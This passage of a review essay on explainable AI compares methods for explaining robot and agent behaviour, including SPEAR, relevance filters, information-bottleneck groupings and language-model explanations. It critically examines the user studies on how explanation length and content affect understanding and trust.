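The integer program has three possible outcomes. In the first, the total is below L, no chosen phrase touches the route, and SPEAR gives the description. In the second, no solution exists because some state on the list has no phrase that is true of it.

The third outcome is a total above L. As long as L is larger than the word cost of any description, this means that even the best available wording leads the listener to avoid part of the desired route. This would happen in the office if "upstairs" were the only phrase the visitor understood. Saying it would keep the visitor off the landing, which is on the route, but without it the visitor would walk into the fire.

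SPEAR then looks for a different route that suits the available words. It finds the route states responsible for the high total, here the landing, and penalises them in its own copy of the true reward function. This changes the best route, perhaps to one of 25 steps that stays on the ground floor. The program starts again with this route as the target. "Upstairs" no longer overlaps it, so the total drops from 101 to 1, and the visitor hears the word and leaves by the ground floor.

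The walk earns 75 instead of 88 because the lack of a better phrase adds 13 steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold for success. This step lets SPEAR change the behaviour it recommends until the available phrases can describe it, and Hayes and Shah's method has no equivalent.

The loop would also catch the error caused by a small penalty, since any overlap pushes the total above L whatever its size. With L at 2, the program selects "upstairs" with a total of 3. Because that exceeds L, it searches for a route that avoids the landing. The visitor gets out safely but walks 13 extra steps so that the program can use three fewer words.

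In some buildings, the loop would never end. Tabrez and colleagues describe it as continuing until there is either a cheap solution or no solution. If every exit were upstairs and "upstairs" were the only phrase available, each new route would overlap the warning as the previous one did, and neither condition would be met. A working version therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds, and something to say when it reaches that limit.

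### Simulated buildings

Tabrez and colleagues tested SPEAR on randomly generated floor plans. On 25-by-25 grids, they ran 100 episodes per map and compared the simulated person's reward before and after the message. The reward rose substantially, both when every move worked and when only 85% of moves went as intended. The predicates were hard to work with because they covered randomly placed round patches rather than rooms or hallways. Predicates for a real building would probably fit its layout better.

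The comparison is easy to win, though, because the simulated person knows of no fires before the message, so almost any true statement about them would help. The test didn't compare SPEAR's messages with a complete list of fires, which a simulated listener could take in without effort. The listener also revises its rewards and replans exactly as the method assumes. The result is good evidence that the algorithm works as designed, but it doesn't show that a simpler description serves people better than an exact one.

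Speed is the clearer gain. On maps where the first attempt gave a low total, SPEAR found a cover within 50 seconds for nearly 10,000 predicates, and the time grew in proportion to the number of predicates. According to Tabrez and colleagues, the Quine-McCluskey method takes 60 to 120 seconds for ten predicates on similar hardware. SPEAR is faster because it computes in advance where each predicate is true, so it doesn't have to merge groups, the step that makes the older method slow. It can also use an inexact cover.

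These figures aren't directly comparable. SPEAR's running time depends on the number of phrases it can choose from, including composites. Thirteen base predicates can produce 8,191 phrases and fourteen can produce 16,383, so 10,000 candidates may come from a vocabulary only slightly larger than the ten predicates of the comparison. Although running time is linear in the number of candidates, it can double with each added base predicate. At 50 seconds per 10,000 candidates, all the composites of 20 base predicates would take almost an hour and a half, and those of 30 would take about two months.

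In practice a designer would give the program only a selection of the composite predicates. Tabrez and colleagues must have done so in one test, which used 100 base predicates, since the full set of composites would have more than $10^{30}$ members. Few listeners would want a phrase with eight conditions anyway. With a few hundred sensible phrases for a building, the linear trend suggests an answer within a couple of seconds. Tabrez and colleagues observed that trend on these maps, but it isn't guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

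The program took longer on maps where it had to search for another route, because it solved the cover problem several times. On a grid of 80 by 80 cells, adding predicates sometimes made the program suddenly faster, because a new predicate could provide a low-cost cover at the first attempt or reduce the number of rounds. The number of states affected the running time more than the number of predicates did, so Tabrez and colleagues recommend simplifying the map before cutting predicates.

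### The listener as a planner

SPEAR's claim that a low-cost sentence is enough depends on four assumptions. First, the listener understands the phrases as the program does. Second, the listener can find a better policy once they have better information about rewards. Third, their poor choices come from mistaken beliefs about rewards, not from bad planning or a wrong idea of what their actions do. Fourth, the effects of actions stay the same during the exchange.

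A wrong guess about the listener matters more here than it would for an exact description. Suppose the program infers that a visitor knows only the north exit, and lists the fires on the way there. If the visitor also knows a west exit and heads for it, they may meet a fire that the message left out because the program predicted a different route. A complete list of fires would be tedious, but it wouldn't depend on the prediction. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that poor inference degrades the advice, and they built SPEAR so that a better inference method can replace the current one. Their two studies with people gave everyone in a group the same messages, so neither tested this inference.

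A person's behaviour can also fit more than one explanation. Someone who turns left into a smoky corridor may not know about the fire, or may know about it and think the left turn leads somewhere else. SPEAR always assumes that they don't know about the fire. A 2018 method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which Tabrez and colleagues discuss in the RARE paper, instead assumes that the person knows the goal but misjudges what their actions will do. It corrects the person's controls without telling them. Neither program would help much if its assumption were wrong. For example, a fire warning is little use to someone who already knows about the fire but is mistaken about where the corridor leads.

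The visitor may struggle to replan well in an emergency. "There's a fire in the central hallway" gives no directions, so they have to remember the building's layout and find a route that avoids the hallway. If the hallway leads to the only exit they know, they need to hear where another one is, and a vague phrase is least likely to be enough in that case.

Fires also spread, so a phrase that leaves the escape route clear now may not describe the danger two minutes later, and the program would have to infer, simulate and speak again. Tabrez himself writes that verbal explanations are not ideal when a situation is very uncertain and keeps changing, and he prefers visual guidance through augmented reality in such cases. A burning building, SPEAR's main example, seems to be one of them.

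The assumptions fit a robot better than a person. In a demonstration by Tabrez and colleagues, a robot, Sawyer, was clearing a table as if everything on it were trash. A second robot, Movo, had information that some objects weren't. When Sawyer reached for an energy drink, Movo inferred the mistake, simulated what Sawyer would do next and announced that there was a bad reward when the energy drink was in the trash. Sawyer updated its reward function and left the drink alone.

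The two robots represented the table differently, so Movo couldn't send its rewards to Sawyer directly. They needed only predicates with roughly the same meaning for both. Sawyer has a reward function and a planner that recomputes its policy when the rewards change, so it matches SPEAR's model of the listener. The demonstration shows that the method can work between machines, but it covers only one task and has no reported failure rate.

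SPEAR also assumes that the listener hears and believes the message. In its model, the correction U takes effect as soon as the program speaks. This assumption can fail, as it did for the two people who lost the block game despite hearing a reason. One had begun to treat the robot as a competitor and doubted its advice. The other was so absorbed in the game that the warning was just "some sound from the robot".

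## The third view: limit what the listener has to take in

Someone absorbed in a game or directing robots through a disaster area has limited attention for an explanation. Researchers who take the third view define an explanation's cost as the attention it uses, and they consider word count a poor measure of that. "I stop when you come close or when someone else does" has eleven words and takes no effort to follow. "I stop when register four is odd" has seven, but most listeners could do nothing with it. Leaving out facts irrelevant to the question and grouping related ones reduces the attention needed, and often shortens the explanation as a side effect.

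### Removing what has no bearing on the question

Boggess and colleagues add a relevance filter to Hayes and Shah's method. Their main example is the team of three rescue robots, a drone and two ground robots. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and either ground robot, removing an obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can fight the fire alone. Each robot has six predicates, two for each task, which record whether it detects the task and whether it has completed it. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring square.

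Suppose someone asks when the drone rescues the victim. Without the filter, the program answers that the drone does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and the first ground robot does not detect the obstacle.

Together, the two clauses exclude only the case in which the first ground robot detects the fire and the obstacle at once. That case probably has nothing to do with the victim. The search for the smallest expression accepts any predicate that separates the target rows from the others, and with only 63 combinations on record, an irrelevant predicate can do that by coincidence. The answer also omits what a rescue worker most needs to know, that the drone can't do the job alone.

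The filter changes three things before the program minimises the expression:

1. The program looks up which robots, predicates and actions bear on the question, in a list written by someone who knows the task. For the rescue, these are all three robots, the predicates for detecting and completing the rescue, and two pairs of actions: the drone rescues together with the first ground robot, or together with the second.
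2. It sorts the recorded states into targets and non-targets. A state is a target only if the team sometimes takes one of those pairs of actions there. Without the filter, a rescue action by the drone is enough.
3. It writes a row for each state using the relevant predicates only, which leaves six columns instead of 18.

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then runs as before. The answer is essentially that the drone rescues the victim when it and the first ground robot both detect the victim, or when it and the second ground robot both do. A listener can check this by looking at a map. The program also has far less to search, since using six predicates instead of 18 reduces the number of possible groups from about 387 million to 728.

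Step 2 slightly changes the question. Suppose the drone sometimes attempts a rescue before any ground robot has arrived. The unfiltered program counts those states as targets because the drone took the action, while the filtered program excludes them. The filtered answer gives the conditions for a joint rescue, which is presumably what the person wanted to know, but it leaves out the early attempts, which a designer would want to fix.

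The filter can also mislead when someone asks what the drone does when it detects the victim. The unfiltered program lists every action recorded in that situation: rescue, move or wait. The filtered program reports only that the drone is most likely to rescue the victim. One action is easier to take in than three, but the published procedure counts only the actions that someone has marked as relevant. Suppose rescuing is the only action marked, and the drone moved on six times in ten, rescued three times and waited once. The program would still report a rescue as most likely.

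### Fewer clauses or better ones

Boggess and colleagues counted clauses with and without the filter on three tasks: search and rescue, a warehouse where robots deliver requested items, and a game in which they collect food. In this table, a dash means the program found no answer within an hour.

| Task | Robots | "When", unfiltered | "When", filtered | "Why not", unfiltered | "Why not", filtered |
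|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescue | 4 | – | 6 | – | 3 |
| Rescue | 5 | – | 10 | – | 4 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Warehouse | 19 | – | 7 | – | 4 |
| Food | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Food | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Food | 9 | – | 2 | – | 2 |

The filter helps most with larger teams. With four food-gathering robots, it cut the answer to the "when" question from ten clauses to two, and the computing time on a laptop from 3.6 seconds to 1.4 milliseconds. With 19 warehouse robots, the filtered program took 3.9 seconds to answer a question that the unfiltered one couldn't answer in an hour. But with three rescue robots, the "when" answer has four clauses with or without the filter, and the filter makes the "why not" answer longer.

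The 116 people who compared charts with animations also tested the filter. Each answered six questions about rescue maps with filtered explanations and six with unfiltered ones. In a typical question, they saw a map and an explanation and judged whether a particular robot would rescue the victim there. On average, they got 5.2 of six right with the filter and 2.3 without it. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven qualities.

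The published significance test overstates the evidence. Its 1,390 degrees of freedom fit a test that treats all 1,392 answers as independent, although each person gave twelve. The result still holds without treating them as independent. The difference is more than eleven standard errors, based on the published standard deviations and the least favourable assumption about how each person's two scores are related.

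It is harder to tell what caused the difference. In the published samples, "when" and "why not" questions offer two answers, while a "what" question offers five besides "I don't know", so someone guessing would average 2.4, about the same as the 2.3 scored with unfiltered explanations. Those explanations therefore seem to have been useless for these questions, not just tiring to read. To predict a rescue, a participant has to know that the drone needs a partner, and the filtered text included that fact.

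Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because the sample questions involve three robots, and for a team of that size only the "what" answers get shorter, from three actions to one. The study didn't test a version that added the facts about cooperation but kept the irrelevant ones, which would have separated the effect of adding facts from the effect of removing them. It also doesn't report separate scores for the three kinds of question.

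### Conditions that may matter

In a team under central control, a program can record what every robot is doing at each moment. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by the same three researchers, drops this assumption. Each robot acts on what it observes nearby, and there is no shared clock to show which of two robots finished first.

The program reads each robot's log to find the order in which the robot completed its tasks. It then merges these orders into one diagram, with arrows from earlier tasks to later ones. If a robot did task A and then joined another robot for task C, A came before C. If a third robot did only task B, the logs don't show whether B came before or after C.

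C may have depended on B, so the program keeps B in the answer but marks it as uncertain. When asked when agents 2 and 4 do task C, the program answers that both must take part, that A must be complete, and that B may need to be. The "may" gives the listener something extra to think about, but without it the program would have to either state a dependency it can't establish or omit one that could be real.

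For comparison, the researchers applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the results. With nine rescue robots, the new method gave 11 conditions, two of them uncertain, while the older one gave 54. With nine food-gathering robots, it gave 24 instead of 104. But in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, it still gave 153 conditions, all of them uncertain, compared with 267. A list of 153 conditions that may matter is too long to be useful, and a relevance filter can't shorten it much when almost everything might be relevant.

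People did better with the new method in two small studies. In one, 20 people answered six questions using summaries of a team's plan. On average, they got 4.25 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older kind. In the other, 21 people answered questions about four robots and four tasks. They scored more than two standard deviations higher with the new explanations on all three kinds of question, and rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities.

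The 21 participants took no longer to answer, even though the new explanations included uncertain conditions that the older ones lacked. This supports the idea that an explanation can include more without taking more effort to understand. Still, a study this small could miss a modest slowdown, and the older explanations again included little about how the robots depend on each other.

### Grouping as a calculation

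Sometimes most of the facts matter, and the program has to group them instead of dropping them. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) computes the groups with the information bottleneck, a method from information theory. Like SPEAR, its program explains a reward function, not a policy.

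Let X be the situation, Y the reward in it, and Z the group that the explanation assigns it to. The method looks for the groups that

$$\text{maximise} \quad I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one learns about one quantity from knowing the other. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first term, informativeness, measures how much the group reveals about the reward. The second, complexity, measures how much it reveals about the exact situation, and so how many distinctions the listener must track. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity.

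Suppose a visitor is equally likely to enter any of four rooms, and the reward is −100 in a burning room and 0 in any other. The copy room is burning, the store room has an even chance of burning, and two offices are safe. One office is upstairs with the copy room, and the other is downstairs with the store room. These are some of the possible groupings:

| Groups | Complexity | Informativeness | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.4 |
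|---|---|---|---|---|
| each room separately | 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| burning / possibly burning / safe | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| dangerous / safe | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| upstairs / downstairs | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| all rooms together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling the two offices apart adds half a bit to what the listener has to take in and reveals nothing about the reward, so the best grouping never separates them. With the lower penalty on complexity, the best grouping separates a certain fire from a possible one. With the higher penalty, it merges the two dangerous rooms. "Upstairs" and "downstairs" are as complex for the listener as "dangerous" and "safe", but almost useless as a guide.

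The calculation does not depend on the length of a phrase. "Crimson" carries more bits than "red" because it picks out a narrower range of colours. Sanneman and colleagues were encouraged by findings that the colour words of many languages are nearly as informative as their complexity allows. This is a reason to expect such groupings to suit people, but the idea still had to be tested on reward functions.

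Informativeness treats each reward as a separate label, so it doesn't register that mistaking 1 for 0.8 is less serious than mistaking 1 for −1. For the tests, they therefore measured distortion, the average squared error of someone who makes the best possible guess from the group:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{Y}(Z_i) - Y_i\right)^2$$

The best guess, $\hat{Y}$, is the group's average reward. A group with rewards of 1 and 0.8 has an average of 0.9 and a distortion of 0.01, while a group with rewards of 1 and −1 has an average of 0 and a distortion of 1.

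### What people did with the groups

Sanneman and colleagues ran two online experiments and analysed the answers of 45 people in each. The first used a five-by-five grid. Participants saw a map divided into one to eight groups of squares, with each group in a single colour. They ranked the squares by value, marked the most rewarding path from a start to a goal, and answered six questions about effort from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Everyone saw one grid whose rewards declined steadily with distance from the best square and one whose rewards were random.

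Among useful groupings, distortion falls as complexity rises, so the two are hard to study separately. The researchers therefore gave some participants groups that the method had computed for the wrong purpose. One set predicted a square's column, which divided the grid into vertical strips. These strips are as tidy as the useful groups but reveal less about the reward.

The second experiment used colours instead of squares, and each colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained. The reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue in one set of questions and jumped up and down in the other. The table shows the rank correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

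| Task | Ranking and distortion | Path and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, jumping rewards | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The strong correlations for ranking partly result from the task's design. Participants had the map in front of them, so someone who read a distorted map correctly would produce a distorted ranking. The correlations show that people could read the maps, but not that they remembered anything afterwards.

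The workload results are more informative but weaker. Only one of the four correlations is significant, but complexity predicted workload in both experiments when the researchers pooled the answers within each one and allowed for some people reporting more effort than others. Each extra bit of complexity added 33.5 points to the workload score in the grid experiment, starting from about 80, and 39.4 points in the colour experiment, starting from about 156.

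The starting points differ by 76 points, more than the effect of two extra bits on the grid. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the layout of an explanation can matter more than the number of groups in it. On the grid, the map lay over the squares where participants drew their path, while in the colour experiment they had to look up each colour's value in one chart and apply it in another. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step, along with lucky guesses by people whose maps gave no information, may also explain why path choices in the colour experiment showed no clear relation to distortion.

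People could also act well without ranking the squares well. The ranking score is the number of comparisons, such as "A is worth more than B", that appear in both the person's ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. With zero distortion, the fitted lines for the grid predict a perfect path but a ranking score of only 0.35 out of 1.

A designer could use such results to set a limit on effort and then find the best explanation within it. If the limit for a grid user were 150 points, the fitted line would put the maximum complexity at about 2.1 bits, enough for four groups of equal size. The program would then choose the groups with the least distortion at that complexity. Because the line is an average over 45 people, setting a limit for one person would require measuring that person's workload.

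### The full list as a competitor

Grouping features is one of several ways to explain a reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sets out the options for a planned experiment. For example, a delivery robot that weighs ten features of a route could state all ten with their weights, or only the three that matter most. It could also merge wet floors, stairs and gravel into "difficult ground", with a single weight. Or it could demonstrate its behaviour instead, such as by showing its best and worst routes.

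They expected descriptions of features to work better in simple settings and demonstrations in complex ones. A setting could be complex because the reward function had many features, the features were hard to interpret, or the environment was large. They also expected that doing other tasks at the same time would reduce understanding with either kind of explanation, but not change which kind worked better.

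Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that more features meant more workload and less understanding. Stating the reward function directly was effective regardless of the number of features, although full or nearly full information was associated with higher workload. Groupings supported understanding better than everything except the direct statement, and in complex settings they were associated with lower workload and better ratings. The main findings do not include the expected advantage of demonstrations.

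These results narrow the case for the third view. If only understanding matters and the listener has time, the full list is hard to improve on. Grouping is more useful to someone who has other work to do, such as an operator watching several robots.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, reports experiments that also varied how many tasks a person had at once and how many robots shared the work. The results point to the same trade-off between complete information and workload. People judged the scenarios with more robots more favourably. Sanneman suggests that many robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few robots with complicated ones. If so, a designer could reduce the listener's effort by simplifying the robots' behaviour itself.

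### Who decides what is relevant

Someone has to write the filter's list of relevant predicates and decide that stairs and gravel belong together. If that person is wrong about the agent, the explanation will contain the same error, and the listener will have no way to notice it.

Suppose the drone has wrongly learned to fly past the victim whenever it detects a fire. The list for rescues has no fire predicates, so states in which the drone helps the victim and states in which it flies past can produce the same row, and no expression can separate them. The published procedure from Boggess and colleagues has no step for this conflict, and whatever sentence it produces can't mention the fire. The unfiltered program could mention it, perhaps among several coincidences. An engineer looking for faults may most need the facts that everyone assumed were irrelevant.

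A defender can reply that every method in this field depends on somebody's choice of predicates. The filter's list is also mostly rules of the task, such as that a rescue takes two robots, and a designer knows these without knowing what the robots have learned. This is a fair defence for tasks with clear rules, but it doesn't help with the faulty drone. A better answer would be to restore missing predicates when the same row appears among both the targets and the non-targets. The program could add them back one at a time until the rows differ, and then name the one that made the difference. This would take some of the time that the filter saves.

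Another approach is to let the listener choose what to hear about. The method in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* can restrict a summary to the robots or tasks a person cares about, such as the robots nearby. This works for people who know what to ask about, but a visitor who hasn't heard of the fire won't ask about it. SPEAR therefore predicts where the listener will go wrong instead of waiting for a question.

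The objection still partly applies to the information bottleneck, which computes the groups itself but needs somebody to choose Y, the quantity that the groups should predict. The vertical strips show what happens when Y is the wrong quantity. The method also needs the true reward function, which designers often don't have, and the exact calculation slows down considerably as the number of situations grows. Sanneman and colleagues expect approximate methods to help with the speed.

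Computed groups may also be hard to describe briefly in words. When rewards decline steadily from one square, a group is a compact area that a phrase like "close to the top corner" might describe. With random rewards, a group can be scattered squares that share nothing but their reward. A map shows both kinds equally well, but a program that explains in words would need many predicates to cover the scattered squares, making the description long again. The ranking results were weaker for random and jumping rewards, which Sanneman and colleagues take as a sign that some reward functions don't divide naturally into groups.

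Sanneman concedes part of the objection, since her experiments indicated that a grouping has to suit the domain, the context and the user. A rescue worker beside the drone needs to know which robots work in pairs, while the engineer who maintains it needs to know about the fire. Someone would therefore have to write a separate list for each of them.

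## The fourth view: let a language model choose the words

The fourth view is that a program should decide what is true of the agent and a language model should choose the wording and length. One reason is that templates read badly, since they string conditions together with "and" and "or". Another is that a fixed vocabulary doesn't have a term for everything. For the robot with three obstacle sensors, a language model could replace three clauses with "when the sensors disagree". It could also write one version for the rescue worker and another for the engineer from the same facts.

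Tabrez and colleagues themselves propose combining predicates with a language model. They say such models plan poorly, but they cite work from 2021 and 2023, which is too old to describe current models. A better reason to let the program decide the content is that anyone can check a list of conditions against the agent's behaviour, which is harder to do with a fluent paragraph.

### From a decision tree to a paragraph

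Zhang and colleagues tested their system mainly on a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The system works in three steps:

1. **Copying the policy.** The system trains a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent. A tree that has learned only from the agent's own runs does well until its first mistake, which can lead to a state the agent never visits. The training method, DAgger, therefore also lets the tree act and adds the states it reaches to the training data, along with what the agent would have done there.
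2. **Extracting the tests.** To explain an action, the system follows the tree from the top to the branch that chose the action, and lists every test on the way with its result. Zhang and colleagues call this list a behaviour representation.
3. **Writing the text.** The system gives a language model a description of the environment, a note on what the list means, three examples, and the list and action to explain. The description corrects likely misunderstandings, such as that rubble blocks movement. The note warns that the agent may not be acting optimally.

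In one of the three examples, the engineer moves east from room (0, 2) to room (1, 2). The path through the tree has 32 tests, including "room (3, 2) doesn't contain rubble" and "medic is not in room (2, 1)". A human expert wrote the explanation for the model to imitate and used only one of these tests. The expert wrote that room (2, 2) contains rubble and that the engineer may be going there to remove it.

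Only these examples and a request for a "concise explanation" limit the length, because the system has no maximum word count or explanation cost. The example isn't especially concise either, at about 60 words with two mentions that room (2, 2) contains rubble.

The list of tests matters most when the agent does something unexpected. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts that replaced the list with samples of the agent's states and actions, or that gave only the current observation. An expert checked whether GPT-4's explanations identified the agent's strategy. In the first two rows of this table, the agent's move was consistent with either strategy.

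| Agent's strategy | Tests from the tree | Sampled states and actions | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rubble on finding it | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore every room first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tests, GPT-4 tended to give the reason a sensible rescuer would have had. This is a serious risk for the fourth view because the explanation sounds right to anyone who also expects the agent to be sensible.

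The tree's tests helped less with details. When an exploring agent was more than one step from its goal, the explanations identified its strategy 90% of the time but the room it was heading for only 25% of the time. They could also leave out what the agent would do next, because the path covers only the current action and contains little about the one after. GPT-4 was asked to predict the agent's next action from the explanation it had written. When a rubble-clearing agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted correctly 40% of the time with the tree's tests and 75% with sampled behaviour.

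In a larger comparison, GPT-4o ranked explanations written by four language models in several environments. The paper reports that explanations based on the tree ranked highest throughout, but its table shows an exception. For GPT-4's explanations of a Pac-Man agent, the version based only on the current observation ranked first for correctness in 40 of 100 cases, and the tree-based version in 32.

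### Better wording or an added goal?

The study with 29 people included a comparison that bears directly on wording. Some participants' explanations listed the tree's tests in template sentences, while others came from a language model that had received the same tests. The odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about four times higher with the model's text. If people were right half the time with the template, four times the odds would mean being right 80% of the time. (This figure follows the paper's appendix. The main text attaches it to a different comparison, but the sample sizes fit the appendix better.)

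Participants also predicted about as well with the model's text as with a human expert's, although they preferred the expert's. The two kinds of text led to different results in only 16 pairs of predictions, so the study could have missed a real difference.

The comparison with the template is good evidence for the system, but the model did more than choose words. "The engineer is looking for rubble" isn't one of the tree's tests, which cover what rooms contain, whether they have been explored, and where the two agents are. The model infers the goal from which tests appear in the list. The improvement over the template could come from the natural wording, from leaving out most of the tests, or from adding the goal, and the study can't separate these effects.

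If the goal is what helps, the proposed division of labour no longer holds, because the model is supplying some of the content. Nobody has verified that content. Before writing, the system checks only whether the tree and the agent choose the same action, and it gives no explanation when they differ. The tree matched the agent in 83% to 96% of cases for the exploring and rubble-clearing strategies, 78% for Pac-Man and 75% for a task of finding a red ball. About a quarter of the agent's actions on the red-ball task would therefore get no explanation.

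The check doesn't catch a tree that picks the right action for the wrong reason. For example, a move east can be towards unexplored rooms or towards rubble, and the actions match either way. The system also doesn't compare the model's finished text with the list of tests.

That leaves the reader to notice any hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't do this reliably, but their data are consistent with people being either very bad or quite good at it. The odds that a participant reported a hallucination were 1.6 times as high when the text contained one, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10 based on the reported standard error.

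### A model that only interprets the question

Terra and colleagues use the language model only to turn a user's question into a database query. The user can ask "when will you tilt the antenna up?" in any wording. The query retrieves the matching records from a log of the agent's behaviour, and ordinary programs do everything else. A wrong query would produce an accurate answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the paper doesn't report how often the model gets the query wrong.

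The program first has to define its predicates. An expert can set the boundaries between "low", "medium" and "high", or the program can find them by training a small decision tree for each measurement. The tree predicts the agent's action from that measurement alone, and the values at which it splits become the boundaries. With two levels per measurement, these boundaries gave more accurate rules than splitting at the median. In the antenna task, the F1 score was 55.8 with the tree's boundaries and 49.0 with the median.

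The program then sorts similar states into groups and writes one clause for each group. Suppose a group contains ten logged states. In four, interference is low and signal power is high. In three, interference is low and signal power is medium. The other three have unusual combinations with high interference. The program keeps the most frequent combinations until they cover a set share of the group, 70% in most of the experiments. Here it keeps the first two combinations, which have only low interference in common, so the clause is "interference is low".

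This is a relaxed description because it leaves out the three unusual states. Because it keeps only the common combinations, it also produces an answer for pole balancing, where Hayes and Shah's exact method gave none.

The number of groups is the only limit on length. In the comparison with Hayes and Shah's method, Terra and colleagues allowed up to 40 groups, which could produce far more clauses than anyone would want to hear. They measure length in clauses, which can be misleading. If the program in the example had to cover only 40% of the group, it would keep just the first combination, and the clause would become "interference is low and signal power is high", which is longer but still counts as one clause. In their experiments, the average length was 15.9 clauses whether the program had to cover 10% or 100% of a group, even though lowering that share can only add conditions to a clause.

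A template turns the clauses into text. Terra and colleagues also tried using three language models for this step, DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, but all three left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. These models are small, so the result is weak evidence about what a more capable one would do, but it does show that a language model can omit content even when a program has already chosen what to include.

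### Turning the text back into rules

Because the text follows a template, a program can convert it back into rules and test them. Each clause becomes a rule for taking a particular action. If the clause was true 200 times in the log and the agent tilted the antenna up in 150 of those cases, the rule for tilting up gets a weight of 0.75. The program picks the action with the highest total weight. If no clause covers a state, the program uses the nearest clause.

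The first test compares the rules' choices with those in the log. The second runs the task with the rules in place of the agent. The table shows the results for the antennas, where the maximum reward is 1 per step.

| Source of the rules | Clauses | F1 score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 17.0 | 60.2 | 0.527 |
| Terra and colleagues, two levels | 16.8 | 59.3 | 0.544 |
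| Terra and colleagues, six levels | 21.4 | 69.5 | 0.497 |
| Six levels, with boundaries adjusted to raise F1 | 20.0 | 70.7 | 0.505 |
| The original agent | – | – | 0.554 |

The longer descriptions matched the agent's choices better but earned less reward when followed. The differences in reward are small, and the paper gives no measure of how much they would vary between runs. Still, the best description for predicting the agent may not be the best one for performing its task. In pole balancing and the lunar lander, the rules failed at the task, which Terra and colleagues attribute to a few wrong actions at critical moments. In the car task, some sets of rules got the car up the hill.

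The tests also help improve the predicates. One procedure moves the boundaries to reduce the number of clauses that appear under more than one action, because a listener who hears the same condition for two actions can't tell which to expect. Across all four tasks, it cut these duplicates from 0.60 to 0.35 on average and shortened the text from 21.3 to 20.6 clauses, with no change in the F1 score. The other procedure moves the boundaries to raise the F1 score, which rose from 75.1 to 76.2 while the text grew to 22.3 clauses.

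Freely written text would be harder to test this way, because a program would first have to interpret it. A language model could do that, as GPT-4 did when it predicted actions from its own explanations. But if the same model writes and interprets the text, it will probably make the same assumptions in both tasks. GPT-4 predicted that agents would clear rubble first, so it might interpret an ambiguous explanation as describing that strategy when a person would understand it differently.

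### Longer text and readers' confidence

A language model can produce three hundred words almost as easily as thirty, so a penalty representing the speaker's effort no longer keeps its text short. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that models trained on people's preferences learn to write longer explanations because people tend to prefer them.

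They also measured how the extra words affect readers. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and a degree of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

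Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a reader rated a right answer higher than a wrong one averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, where guessing would give 0.5.

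The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are old models, but the effect is about how people read. With a more accurate model, the extra confidence would be misplaced less often and so do less harm.

The shortest explanations may not be the most useful either. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions, with explanations of 42 to 150 words. Using a statistical model, they estimated that readers noticed a wrong answer 25% of the time with the shortest third of explanations, 54% with the middle third and 31% with the longest. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 36% to 71% for the middle third. Each question had only one explanation, and only seven of the answers were wrong, so a couple of unusually difficult questions could produce the same pattern.

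The text's content seems to matter more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The percentages below are derived from the published accuracy and recall figures.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
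|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

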